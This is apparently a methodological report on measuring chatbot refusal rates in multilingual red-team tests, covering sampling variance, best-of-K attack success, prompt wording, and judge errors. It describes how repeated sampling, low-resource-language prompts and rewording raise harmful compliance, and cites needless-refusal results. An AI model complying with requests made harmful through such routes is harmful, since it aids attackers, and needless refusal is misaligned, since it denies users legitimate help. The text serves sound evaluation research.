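| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes involve partial answers. On average, the label changed at least once across the twenty answers for 24.9% of prompts. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers this to 11.4%.

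Larsen doesn't report ρ, but his figures imply a rough lower limit. At temperature 1.0, 7.4% of Llama's answers on average differed from the most common label for their prompt, so W is at most about 0.074. Llama's refusal rate over all temperatures was 79%, so the total variance, B + W, is about 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.16. Most of the variance is therefore between prompts, and ρ is at least about 0.55. At that value, fifteen prompts can't provide as much information as more than 27 independent answers, however many times each prompt is repeated. At temperature 0, the same calculation gives a ρ of at least 0.9.

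Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because at temperature 1.0 a single Llama answer matched the majority label of all five only 90.3% of the time. This is good advice for finding out how a model treats a particular prompt, but it matters less for an overall refusal rate, because one answer per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate. The model will happen to comply with some prompts it usually refuses and refuse some it usually answers, and over many prompts these errors tend to cancel out.

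When each answer costs money, it is usually better to spend the budget on new prompts than on repeated answers to the same ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on more questions and, once those ran out, on different wordings.

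In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per prompt to find out which prompts were unusually difficult in which languages. They chose ten using a simulation in which a single underlying trait determined each model's safety. With one answer per prompt, the main pattern in the simulated data accounted for only 24% of the variance, because random variation between answers hid the trait. It accounted for 73% with ten answers and more than 85% with thirty.

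These percentages don't apply to the precision of a refusal rate. At ρ = 0.5, ten answers to a prompt provide as much information as 1.8 independent answers, and thirty provide as much as 1.9.

In their real data, Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots answered less consistently in low-resource languages. A single answer is therefore weaker evidence of how a chatbot usually responds to a given prompt in Swahili than in English. ρ may also differ between languages, so the same number of repeated answers could give different effective sample sizes.

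### What temperature 0 removes

Temperature 0 removes the random choice of tokens, and with it most of the within-prompt variance, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Larsen compared the five answers to each prompt at temperature 0 character by character. All five were identical for 73% of the prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers at each step, so the order of the calculations slightly affects the result. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two possible next pieces of text are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's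 answer to one prompt changed from the 58th piece of text onwards when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together. With 32 or 128 copies, the answer was the same as for a single copy. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the type and number of processors can also change the answers, and more precise arithmetic makes such changes less common.

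The judge can also add variation. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times at temperature 0, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for nine of those prompts. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not reduce the randomness that comes from the choice of prompts, and it can change the compliance rate. In the simplest case, the model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies. A model that then complies with a prompt 30% of the time at temperature 1 never complies at temperature 0, because refusal is more probable. Messing also notes that the single answer at temperature 0 can hide a great deal of uncertainty in the model.

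Miller calculates the effect of lowering the temperature when refusal probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between prompts (B) is 1/12 and the variance within prompts (W) is 1/6. At temperature 0, every probability becomes either 0 or 1, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, so a test with one answer per prompt is no more precise, and repeated answers can no longer improve it. If the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, lowering the temperature to 0 also raises the average refusal rate from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

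Dahir lost little by collecting only one answer per prompt at temperature 0. But his refusal rates apply to the model at that temperature and could be different at the settings people use.

### One answer or the best of K

Repeated answers also allow testers to measure something else, namely whether a chatbot complies at least once in several attempts. If each answer to a prompt has a probability p of being a compliance, the probability of at least one compliance in K independent answers is

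1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each answer to a prompt has probability p = 1% of complying, the chance that at least one of K = 50 independent answers complies is 39%. For p = 5%, it is 92%. The single-answer rate describes how often the model complies when someone asks once, and the best-of-K rate describes what a persistent attacker can achieve. Research papers call both attack success rates.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat that used different numbers of answers per request. The newer attack had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the older one. The newer attack generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model chose the most promising, while the older attack received a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of compliance on each attempt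 succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 combinations of sampling settings, such as different temperatures. They collected 49 answers for every request and setting, or about 240,000 per model. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-answer rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer had practically no chance of success. Over 49 attempts, a small chance is often enough. (For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-answer rate also rose noticeably with temperature.)

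They then tried 160 prompts from a large study of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak text. At a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the prompts got at least one answer out of 50 that counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for one answer per prompt and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, with most of the others below 60% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating a prompt may work about as well as many sophisticated attacks.

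The 83% still doesn't mean the model gives dangerous help with most harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 prompts are barely harmful, including one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Labelling errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for compliances, independently each time, it will record at least one "success" in 50 answers for 39% of the prompts that the model always refuses.

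The 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 is also a best-of-K rate, with four translations in place of four repeated answers. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the four languages' individual rates would have combined to 84%. The actual figure is a little lower, presumably because the same requests tended to work in several languages.

### Why K must match across languages

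Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of complying each time it receives a harmful prompt, in English and Somali alike. A tester who collects one answer per prompt in English, but ten in Somali and counts the prompt as a success if any of them complies, will find compliance rates of about 5% and 40%. The 35-point difference comes entirely from the number of attempts.

Readers who have only the two percentages can't correct for this. A best-of-ten rate of 40% could mean that every prompt has a 5% chance of success per answer, or that 40% of the prompts always succeed and the others never do, so the single-answer rate could be 5% or 40%.

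Even with the same K in both languages, the choice of K can determine which language looks worse. A chatbot might always comply with a fifth of the prompts in one language and never with the rest, but have a 5% chance of complying with each prompt in another. With one answer per prompt, the rates are 20% and 5%. If one compliant answer out of 50 is enough to count, they are 20% and 92%. This could affect real comparisons, since Zhang and colleagues found less consistent answers in low-resource languages, and repetition raises the measured rate most for prompts that succeed only occasionally.

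Testers can avoid the problem by publishing the number of answers and compliances for each prompt. If c of the m answers to a prompt are compliances, readers can estimate its best-of-K rate for any K up to m:

1 − C(m − c, K)/C(m, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For two compliances in ten answers, the single-answer rate is 20% and the best-of-three rate is 53%. The rate for a language is the average over its prompts. A tester with ten answers per prompt in Somali and only one in English can still use these counts to compare the single-answer rates.

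## How prompt wording changes the rate

Repeated answers to one prompt show only how a chatbot responds to that wording. It may refuse one phrasing of a harmful request and comply with another, so a refusal rate describes the model, the set of prompts and the test settings together. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests the prompts represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. Two tests of the same model can produce different rates if they differ in any of these.

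### One wording out of many

A tester who writes a prompt picks one of many possible phrasings. The usual confidence interval covers some of the uncertainty this causes. If the tester chooses a phrasing independently for each request, some prompts will happen to be blunt and others polite. These differences add to the variation between prompts, which the interval already reflects.

In practice, one person often writes or selects all the prompts in a similar style, and the same system prompt precedes every one of them. A shared style can shift all the answers in the same direction, and the test contains only one observation of its effect. If a tester spreads n prompts evenly over s randomly chosen styles and collects one answer to each, the variance of the refusal rate is roughly

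variance = S/s + V/n

S is the variance of the refusal rate between prompt styles, and V is the variance of single answers within a style. If the tester uses only one style, adding prompts reduces V/n but not S. The binomial interval covers only V/n, so it applies to harmful requests written in that style, not to requests worded in other ways.

Prompt wording can have a large effect on a model's answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) examined personality tests of 13 open language models. For most models and most test items, changes between equivalent wordings explained more of the variation in answers than the trait the test was meant to measure.

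### Clark's argument and the main reply

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark accused his own field of ignoring this kind of uncertainty, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his main example, a thought experiment he took from Coleman. An experimenter wants to show that nouns score higher than verbs on some measure, such as reading time. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of volunteers and finds a statistically significant difference. A colleague picks other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction.

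Both researchers can be right about the words they used. They go wrong when they generalize to all nouns and verbs from a calculation that allows only for differences between people. Testing more volunteers would make each researcher more confident without making their words more representative.

Statisticians call a factor random if its values are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to learn about, and fixed if only the values in the study matter. In a multilingual red-team test, the languages are fixed, because the tester wants to know about those particular languages, such as Somali. The requests and their wordings are usually random, because they stand for others that people might send. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how confusing fixed and random factors affects the false-alarm rate. In extreme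 cases, the usual tests produced false alarms at least ten times as often as they should have, which means at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%.

The main reply is that a claim limited to the tested prompts, such as one about ADL's eight prompts, doesn't need to allow for others. A developer who wants to know whether an update has changed a chatbot's answers to a fixed list of 100 Somali prompts can compare the answers from before and after. But if the developer then calls the result the chatbot's refusal rate in Somali, they commit the fallacy again, because that claim also covers untested prompts.

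Schuurman (2011) summarises another reply, in which Raaijmakers and others argue that researchers often match their materials carefully instead of drawing them at random, and that good matching removes much of the bias that worried Clark. In multilingual tests, researchers usually do this by sending the same requests in every language. Matching helps less if a wording has a stronger effect in one language than in another.

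The modern remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between languages while allowing for random variation between items. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes how language researchers have adopted such models. But if a test uses only one style of wording, no model can estimate how much the style matters.

### What paraphrases do to refusal rates

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured the effect directly. They took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and prepared five versions of each: the original, a paraphrase, a more indirect phrasing, a Chinese translation and a mixture of English and Chinese. They sent all of them to five models at temperature 0 with the same system prompt, and a version of Claude labelled the answers. These are the refusal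 rates for four of the versions:

| Model | Original English | English paraphrase | Indirect English | Chinese translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 77.8% | 70.5% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 71.6% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 78.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% |

Plain paraphrases changed the refusal rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Indirect versions changed it by 3 to 10 points, lowering it for four models and raising it for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the indirect English wording changed the rate more than translation into Chinese did. Part of this effect may come from changes in what was being requested, since Claude classified only 82% of the indirect versions as keeping the original intent, compared with 92% of the paraphrases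 and 94% of the translations.

Responses to individual requests varied much more across the five versions than the averages did, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the averages. The GPT models refused 15% to 18% of the requests in some versions but not in others. The figure was 24% for DeepSeek-V3, 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with a single answer per prompt, random variation can look like an effect of wording. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent each original prompt five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 almost always phrased its answers differently, but neither model gave an unsafe answer on repetition to a request it had first answered safely. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most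 mixed results.

The word "underestimate" in the paper's title refers to the share of requests for which at least one of the five versions produced unsafe content. This share ranged from 12% to 28% across the models, compared with 5% to 19% for the originals alone. It could not have been lower than the originals' rate, because the original is one of the five versions. The originals do not underestimate the average rate, since unsafe compliance over the five models averaged 12.4% for the originals, 11.1% for the paraphrases and 7.9% for the indirect versions.

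These figures give a rough idea of how much uncertainty a shared style adds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the refusal rates for the three English wordings have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If styles generally differ by that much and the true rate is near 50%, allowing for them changes the margin of error as follows:

| Prompts, all in one style | Sampling error only | With variation between styles |
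|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±25 points | ±27 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±10 points |

Differences of this size add little uncertainty to a test as small as Dahir's compared with the shortage of prompts, but they can be the main source of uncertainty in a large test.

Other changes of wording have larger effects. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent one model the same 647 harmful requests in three wordings. Depending on the wording, the model complied at least once in eight tries with 1.9%, 11.0% or 52.6% of the requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that even a single word can have a measurable, though modest, effect in small open models, and recommends that safety evaluations control for vocabulary.

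### A sentence in front of the prompt

A tester may also add the same text to every prompt, for example to explain who is asking. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested a prefix in which the user claims to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 and used DeepL to translate the prompts and the prefix into French and German.

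The prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection built to measure needless refusal. They look dangerous but are harmless, so every refusal is a mistake, and a higher refusal rate does not mean that a model is safer. We can see from the results how far a one-sentence prefix can move a refusal rate, but not how the prefix would affect truly harmful requests.

The team used 200 prompts on each of five topics. With the prefix, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of violence-related prompts rose from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Each rate has a sampling error of at most about seven points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the increases.

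Kucherenko and colleagues also reworded the prefix without changing its meaning and tested the new version on 200 English prompts about sexual topics. Llama's refusals barely changed, from 15 to 16, but those of Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, rose from 29 to 55. With a similar prefix about a defence lawyer, Apertus's refusals rose from 34 to 57. The paper's main text says that the exact phrasing "does not significantly affect the results". This is fair for the direction of the effect, since both versions of the prefix increased refusals, but for Apertus the size depended heavily on the phrasing.

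Some of the language gaps in Dahir's pilot are small compared with wording effects like these. The 7-point gap between English and Arabic, a single refusal out of fifteen, is within the range that indirect phrasing produced for Zhou and colleagues. The 53-point gap for Swahili is much larger but similar to the biggest wording effects in the other studies. None of the studies found an effect as large as the 100-point gap for Somali. The choice of English wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Somali gap, although the pilot can't rule out that a different wording would have narrowed it.

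### How two wordings can reverse the order of two languages

A wording that lowers the refusal rate equally in two languages leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap changes only if the wording has a stronger effect in one language than in the other. Here is an invented example, with the same 100 harmful requests in two wordings:

| | Refusals in English | Refusals in Swahili | Language gap |
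|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 90 | 75 | +15 points |
| Wording B | 60 | 70 | −10 points |

Switching from wording A to wording B lowers the refusal rate by 30 points in English but only 5 in Swahili, so the gap between the languages shifts by 25 points. A tester who uses only wording A will report that the chatbot is safer in English, while one who uses only wording B will report that it is safer in Swahili. Both counts are correct, and both testers kept the wording the same across languages. If they pooled their results, the refusal rates would be nearly equal, at 75% in English and 72.5% in Swahili.

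Something similar happened in the study by Kucherenko and colleagues. Besides the OR-Bench prompts, they gave the models 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments and asked for the key information. The table shows refusal rates without and with the supreme court prefix:

| Model and material | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, OR-Bench, no prefix | 7.3% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
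| Llama 3.1 8B, OR-Bench, prefix | 13.2% | 46.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, court texts, no prefix | 18.8% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, court texts, prefix | 69.0% | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B, OR-Bench, no prefix | 5.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Apertus 8B, OR-Bench, prefix | 12.2% | 25.1% | 3.5% |

Without the prefix, Llama's refusal rate on the court texts was about 7 points higher in German than in English. With the prefix, it was about 40 points higher in English. Apertus refused the OR-Bench prompts most often in English without the prefix and most often in French with it.

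The material mattered just as much. In the same study, with the prefix, Llama's refusal rate was 40 points higher in German than in English on OR-Bench, but 40 points lower on the court texts. The 1,652 paragraphs come from only 200 judgments, so they amount to fewer than 1,652 independent observations, but that can't account for differences this large.

The prefix also had only one translation per language. Since a new phrasing nearly doubled Apertus's refusals in English, some of the difference between its French and German results may come from how DeepL phrased the prefix.

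A tester can look for such reversals by using at least two wordings in every language and reporting the rates for each wording. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to spread the requests over several wordings, as long as each request has the same wording in all languages.

### Whether the prompts are harmful at all

Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 prompts from a study by Chu and others, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. The models in the original comparison complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Such high rates are less alarming if many of the prompts are innocuous.

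Chu and others reported that attacks involving political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They checked the ten prompts in this category against the version of OpenAI's usage policy that probably applied at the time, and found that answering one would clearly have violated it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts asked whether the chatbot could do something, without asking it to do it. In one case, Llama 3 took the request to be about marketing, replied that it could help, and asked for more details.

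Innocuous prompts raise the compliance rate in every language, and they can also make a gap between languages look smaller. If 40 of 100 prompts are harmless, a chatbot will probably answer them in both English and Swahili. Suppose it refuses 90% of the other 60 in English and 60% in Swahili. The gap on harmful prompts is 30 points, but across all 100 prompts the chatbot refuses 54 in English and 36 in Swahili, a gap of 18 points.

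Blatantly harmful prompts can also hide a difference between languages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused all fifteen of Dahir's prompts in both English and French, so these results don't show whether it would treat the two languages alike on requests that are harder to recognise as harmful.

AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers could have trained newer models to refuse its exact English prompts. Those models would then refuse these prompts more often than new English requests, making the gap between English and other languages look wider than it is.

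### Prompts chosen because they worked

Some prompt sets consist of attacks that have already succeeded against a model. They are useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a developer has fixed them, but the compliance rate on them is a poor measure of compliance with harmful requests in general. At temperature 0, the model used to select the prompts will comply with nearly all of them, because the testers discarded the prompts that failed.

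This kind of selection can also create a language gap where none exists. Suppose a chatbot complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests in English and 100 of the same 1,000 in Swahili, and 40 of the requests succeed in both languages. A tester who keeps only the 100 that worked in Swahili and translates them into English will find compliance rates of 100% in Swahili and 40% in English. Starting with the English successes would reverse the gap.

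The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark may have this problem. In March 2026 the data-science platform Zindi and the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, invited people to attack language models in African languages. According to Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and 4,216 validated tests went into the benchmark. Tech.africa doesn't explain what validation involved. If an attack had to work on a model to qualify, a high compliance rate on the benchmark partly reflects that selection.

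The published material contains no failure rates for any model, as Tech.africa points out. The ratio of 4,216 to 42,000 is not a success rate, since the organisers may have rejected submissions for reasons other than failure, such as duplication. A third of the tests are in Swahili and only 3% in Amharic, but these shares are little evidence about safety, for the same reason as the language shares in IMDA's challenge.

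Future users of the benchmark can calculate such rates for each language, but comparing them will be difficult. Unless the organisers translated the same attacks into all eight languages, the Swahili and Hausa tests contain different requests in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same problem with comparing categories of harm, since one category may have easier prompts. A model that complies more often with the Hausa tests might be less safe in Hausa, or the Hausa speakers might have written better attacks.

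## How answers are labelled, and how labelling errors differ by language

Once a model has answered the prompts, the judge has to label each answer. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir's follow-up to the pilot, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7 of 100 harmful Somali prompts, complied with 12, and gave unclear answers to the other 81. A tester who counts every answer except a refusal as a failure would report a failure rate of 93%, while one who counts only compliance would report 12%.

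### Three labels instead of two

Dahir took 50 prompts from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench and paired each with a Somali translation that he had checked himself. The prompts cover seven categories, including chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and self-harm. He ran four small open models at temperature 0 and collected one answer from each model to each prompt in each language, 800 in all.

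The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw each prompt with its answer and chose one of three labels. A bare safety warning counted as a refusal. Any substantive harmful content counted as compliance, even if it was incomplete or followed a disclaimer. The judge labelled an answer unclear if it was empty, incoherent, off-topic or in an unrelated language. These are the counts out of 100:

| Model | Language | Refused | Complied | Unclear |
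|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| | Somali | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Somali | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Somali | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| | Somali | 25 | 4 | 71 |

None of the 400 English answers was unclear, compared with 273 of the 400 Somali ones. All four models refused far less often in Somali, but Aya and Qwen did not comply more often. Aya's refusals fell from 83 in English to 5 in Somali and its compliances from 17 to 4, so it looks much less safe in Somali if judged by refusals, but safer if judged by compliances. Qwen complied with four prompts in each language, although its refusal rate was 71 percentage points lower in Somali.

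Dahir also read the 30 Somali answers labelled as compliances to see how coherent they were. Only nine were coherent passages written mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. The others included short assertions, repetitive or ungrammatical Somali, and technical text full of code. The label therefore covers answers of very different value to an attacker, though an answer in broken Somali can still be harmful if it contains working code. Dahir did not score the severity of the answers.

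### Three rates from the same answers

These counts give three different rates for each model in Somali:

| Model | Refused, share of all answers | Complied, share of all answers | Refused, share of classifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 5% | 4% | 56% (5 of 9) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 10% | 86% (60 of 70) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 12% | 37% (7 of 19) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | 4% | 86% (25 of 29) |

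The first column gives the probability that someone who sends a harmful Somali prompt gets a recognisable refusal. This is the right rate for a developer who wants the chatbot to decline such requests clearly in every language. The second column gives the probability that the person gets substantive harmful content, which matters more for estimating the danger.

The last column leaves out the unclear answers and gives the percentage of the remaining, classifiable answers that were refusals. By this measure Gemma and Qwen look equally safe, although Gemma refused more than twice as many prompts. This rate is also the least certain of the three. Aya gave only nine classifiable answers, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 27% to 81%. The prompts that produce classifiable answers may also be unusual, for instance because they contain more English loan words. If so, comparing this rate with the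 English one would compare different sets of prompts.

When a test has only two labels, unclear answers must be given one of them. Cohere Labs Community's *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of a multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on harmful prompts that mixed languages. The model refused 66% of the prompts and gave confused answers to about 30%. Labelling answers only as safe or unsafe would have given a safety rate of 96%, because the confused answers would have counted as safe.

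### Harmless prompts as a control

A model that can barely write Somali will produce few clear refusals, however good its safety training. To see how much of the gap might come from weak Somali, Dahir gave the same models 50 harmless Somali prompts and labelled the answers himself. The last column of this table repeats the refusal rate on harmful prompts for comparison:

| Model | On topic, harmless prompts | Helpful, harmless prompts | Refused, harmless prompts | Refused, harmful prompts |
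|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 22% | 2% | 34% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 32% | 4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 12% | 25% |

Llama stayed on topic for only 3 of the 50 harmless prompts, so weak Somali is enough to explain its 81 unclear answers to the harmful ones. Those answers are little evidence of what it would do if it understood the request. Qwen wrote mainly in Somali in 88% of its answers, but none of them was on topic, so software that checks only the language of an answer would miss the problem.

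Gemma is the only model whose refusals clearly depend on whether the prompt is harmful. Its 30 unclear answers may also come from weak Somali, since 38% of its answers to harmless prompts were off topic. Its ten compliances are harder to explain by weak Somali. Gemma refused the English versions of all ten, so they are the best evidence in the study that safety training can fail in Somali even when the model gives a usable answer.

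In Somali, Aya refused 17 of 50 harmless prompts but only 5 of 100 harmful ones, so its refusals are poor evidence that it recognised harm. Some of the difference in refusal rates could come from the labelling, because Dahir judged the answers to the harmless prompts and Claude judged most of the answers to the harmful ones.

The control can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from safety and how much from language ability. Dahir added it after seeing the main results, and he did not match the harmless prompts to the harmful ones. He also ran three of the four models in compressed versions to save memory, and compression may hurt their Somali more than their English. The full-size models might give fewer unclear answers.

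### Unclear answers in other African languages

The same pattern appears in much larger models. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on harmful prompts in English and several African languages. It used human-checked translations of a public set of 100 prompts, a second version of that set adapted to African settings, and 343 new prompts. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers as refused, jailbroken (compliance) or deflected. "Deflected" roughly corresponds to "unclear", but also covers evasive answers.

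The average refusal rate across the models and six African languages was 63%, compared with 78% in English. The compliance rate was only about one point higher, at 17% compared with 16%. Unclear answers accounted for nearly all of the drop in refusals, rising from 6% to 20%.

Individual models differ widely:

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Complied, English | Complied, African languages |
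|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 18% | 40% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 43% | 14% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | 72% | 79% | 23% | 9% |

The refusal rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each fell by about 38 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, unclear answers rose by the same amount, while for Haiku a rise in compliance accounted for about half of the drop. A table of refusal rates alone would not show this difference.

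As a control, Akinode and colleagues also tested 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. DeepSeek-3.2 gave unclear answers to 11% of these in English, 16% in Swahili and 47% in Amharic. Much of the confusion therefore has nothing to do with harmful content.

Two comparisons in *TukaBench* give conflicting evidence on whether a model that gives an unclear answer would refuse or comply if it understood the prompt better. Mixing English into the African-language prompts made unclear answers less common, and the average compliance rate also fell, by 1 to 8 points for the six models in the main comparison. Better understanding seems to have led mostly to refusals. But on the new prompts in Amharic, Grok 4.3 gave unclear answers much less often than Grok 3 (27% compared with 50%) and complied more often (18% compared with 13%). So the next version of a model may not refuse a prompt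 that gets an unclear answer today.

### From 5 in 15 to 12 in 100

The pilot and the follow-up both found that most of Llama's Somali answers were unclear. Apart from chance, several changes to the test could explain why the compliance rate was 33% in the pilot and only 12% in the follow-up:

| | Pilot | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Prompts | 15 from AdvBench, five categories | 100 from AdvBench and HarmBench, seven categories |
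| System prompt | none mentioned | in English, asking for a "helpful, harmless, and honest assistant" |
| Judge | keyword rule, with Dahir reviewing ambiguous answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Dahir labelling answers it declined |
| Somali refusals, compliances and unclear answers | 0, 5 and 10 | 7, 12 and 81 |

The new system prompt probably discouraged compliance, if it had any effect in Somali. The change of judge could have raised or lowered the rate. A keyword rule cannot reliably distinguish a harmful answer from an irrelevant one when neither contains a refusal phrase. Claude could read the whole answer, but it was instructed to count even a fragment of harmful content as compliance.

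*The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes* does not report labels from a second judge. Running the new judge on the pilot's fifteen Somali answers would take little effort and would show how much of the difference comes from the labelling.

### How a judge's errors move the rate

Two error rates describe a judge that decides whether answers are compliances. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual compliances that the judge labels as compliances. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other answers that it wrongly labels as compliances. If the true compliance rate is α, the expected observed rate is

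observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term counts the compliances that the judge finds, and the second counts its false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each comply with half of the prompts, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the expected observed compliance rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second, so it misses more compliances in the first and raises more false alarms in the second.

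The same thing can happen with two languages. Suppose a chatbot complies with 10% of harmful prompts in both English and Swahili. In English the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%, but in Swahili the figures are 80% and 15%. The expected rates are

English: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.3%

Swahili: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 21.5%

The chatbot seems to comply almost twice as often in Swahili, but the true compliance rates are the same. Most of the Swahili answers labelled as compliant are false positives, because 90% of the answers are non-compliant and even a modest false positive rate produces many errors among them.

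Errors can also hide a real difference. If the true rates are 10% in English and 20% in Swahili, and the judge misses half of the Swahili compliances but makes no other mistakes, the measured rate will be 10% in both.

Error rates can differ between languages even if the judge reads both equally well. Refusals and unclear answers both count as non-compliances, but some are easier to label than others. If a judge mistook 1% of refusals and 10% of unclear answers for compliances in every language, its FPR would be 1% in English, where Llama gave only refusals, and about 9% in Somali, where it gave 7 refusals and 81 unclear answers.

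### Checking the judge by hand

Dahir checked his judge, Claude, on a random sample of 80 answers. Claude had declined to label six of them, which left 74 to compare. Dahir and Claude agreed on every one: 41 refusals, 27 unclear answers and 6 compliances. Their Cohen's kappa was therefore 1.00, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Dahir gives this result little weight. The refusals were mostly short, standard phrases and the unclear answers were obvious nonsense, so almost any judge could have told them apart. He expects more disagreement where answers are hedged or only partly comply. He also wrote or verified the translations, and he could see Claude's label and reasoning as he checked each answer. He calls the exercise a consistency check rather than an independent verification.

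The sample is also too small to rule out substantial labelling error. Finding all six compliances is compatible with a TPR as low as 61%, the lower end of the Wilson interval. For the 68 other answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% for the FPR. Applied to the 370 Somali answers that were not labelled as compliances, that rate would produce around 16 false alarms, compared with the 30 Somali compliances the study counted in total. The sample also mixes English and Somali answers, and Dahir doesn't report results for each language.

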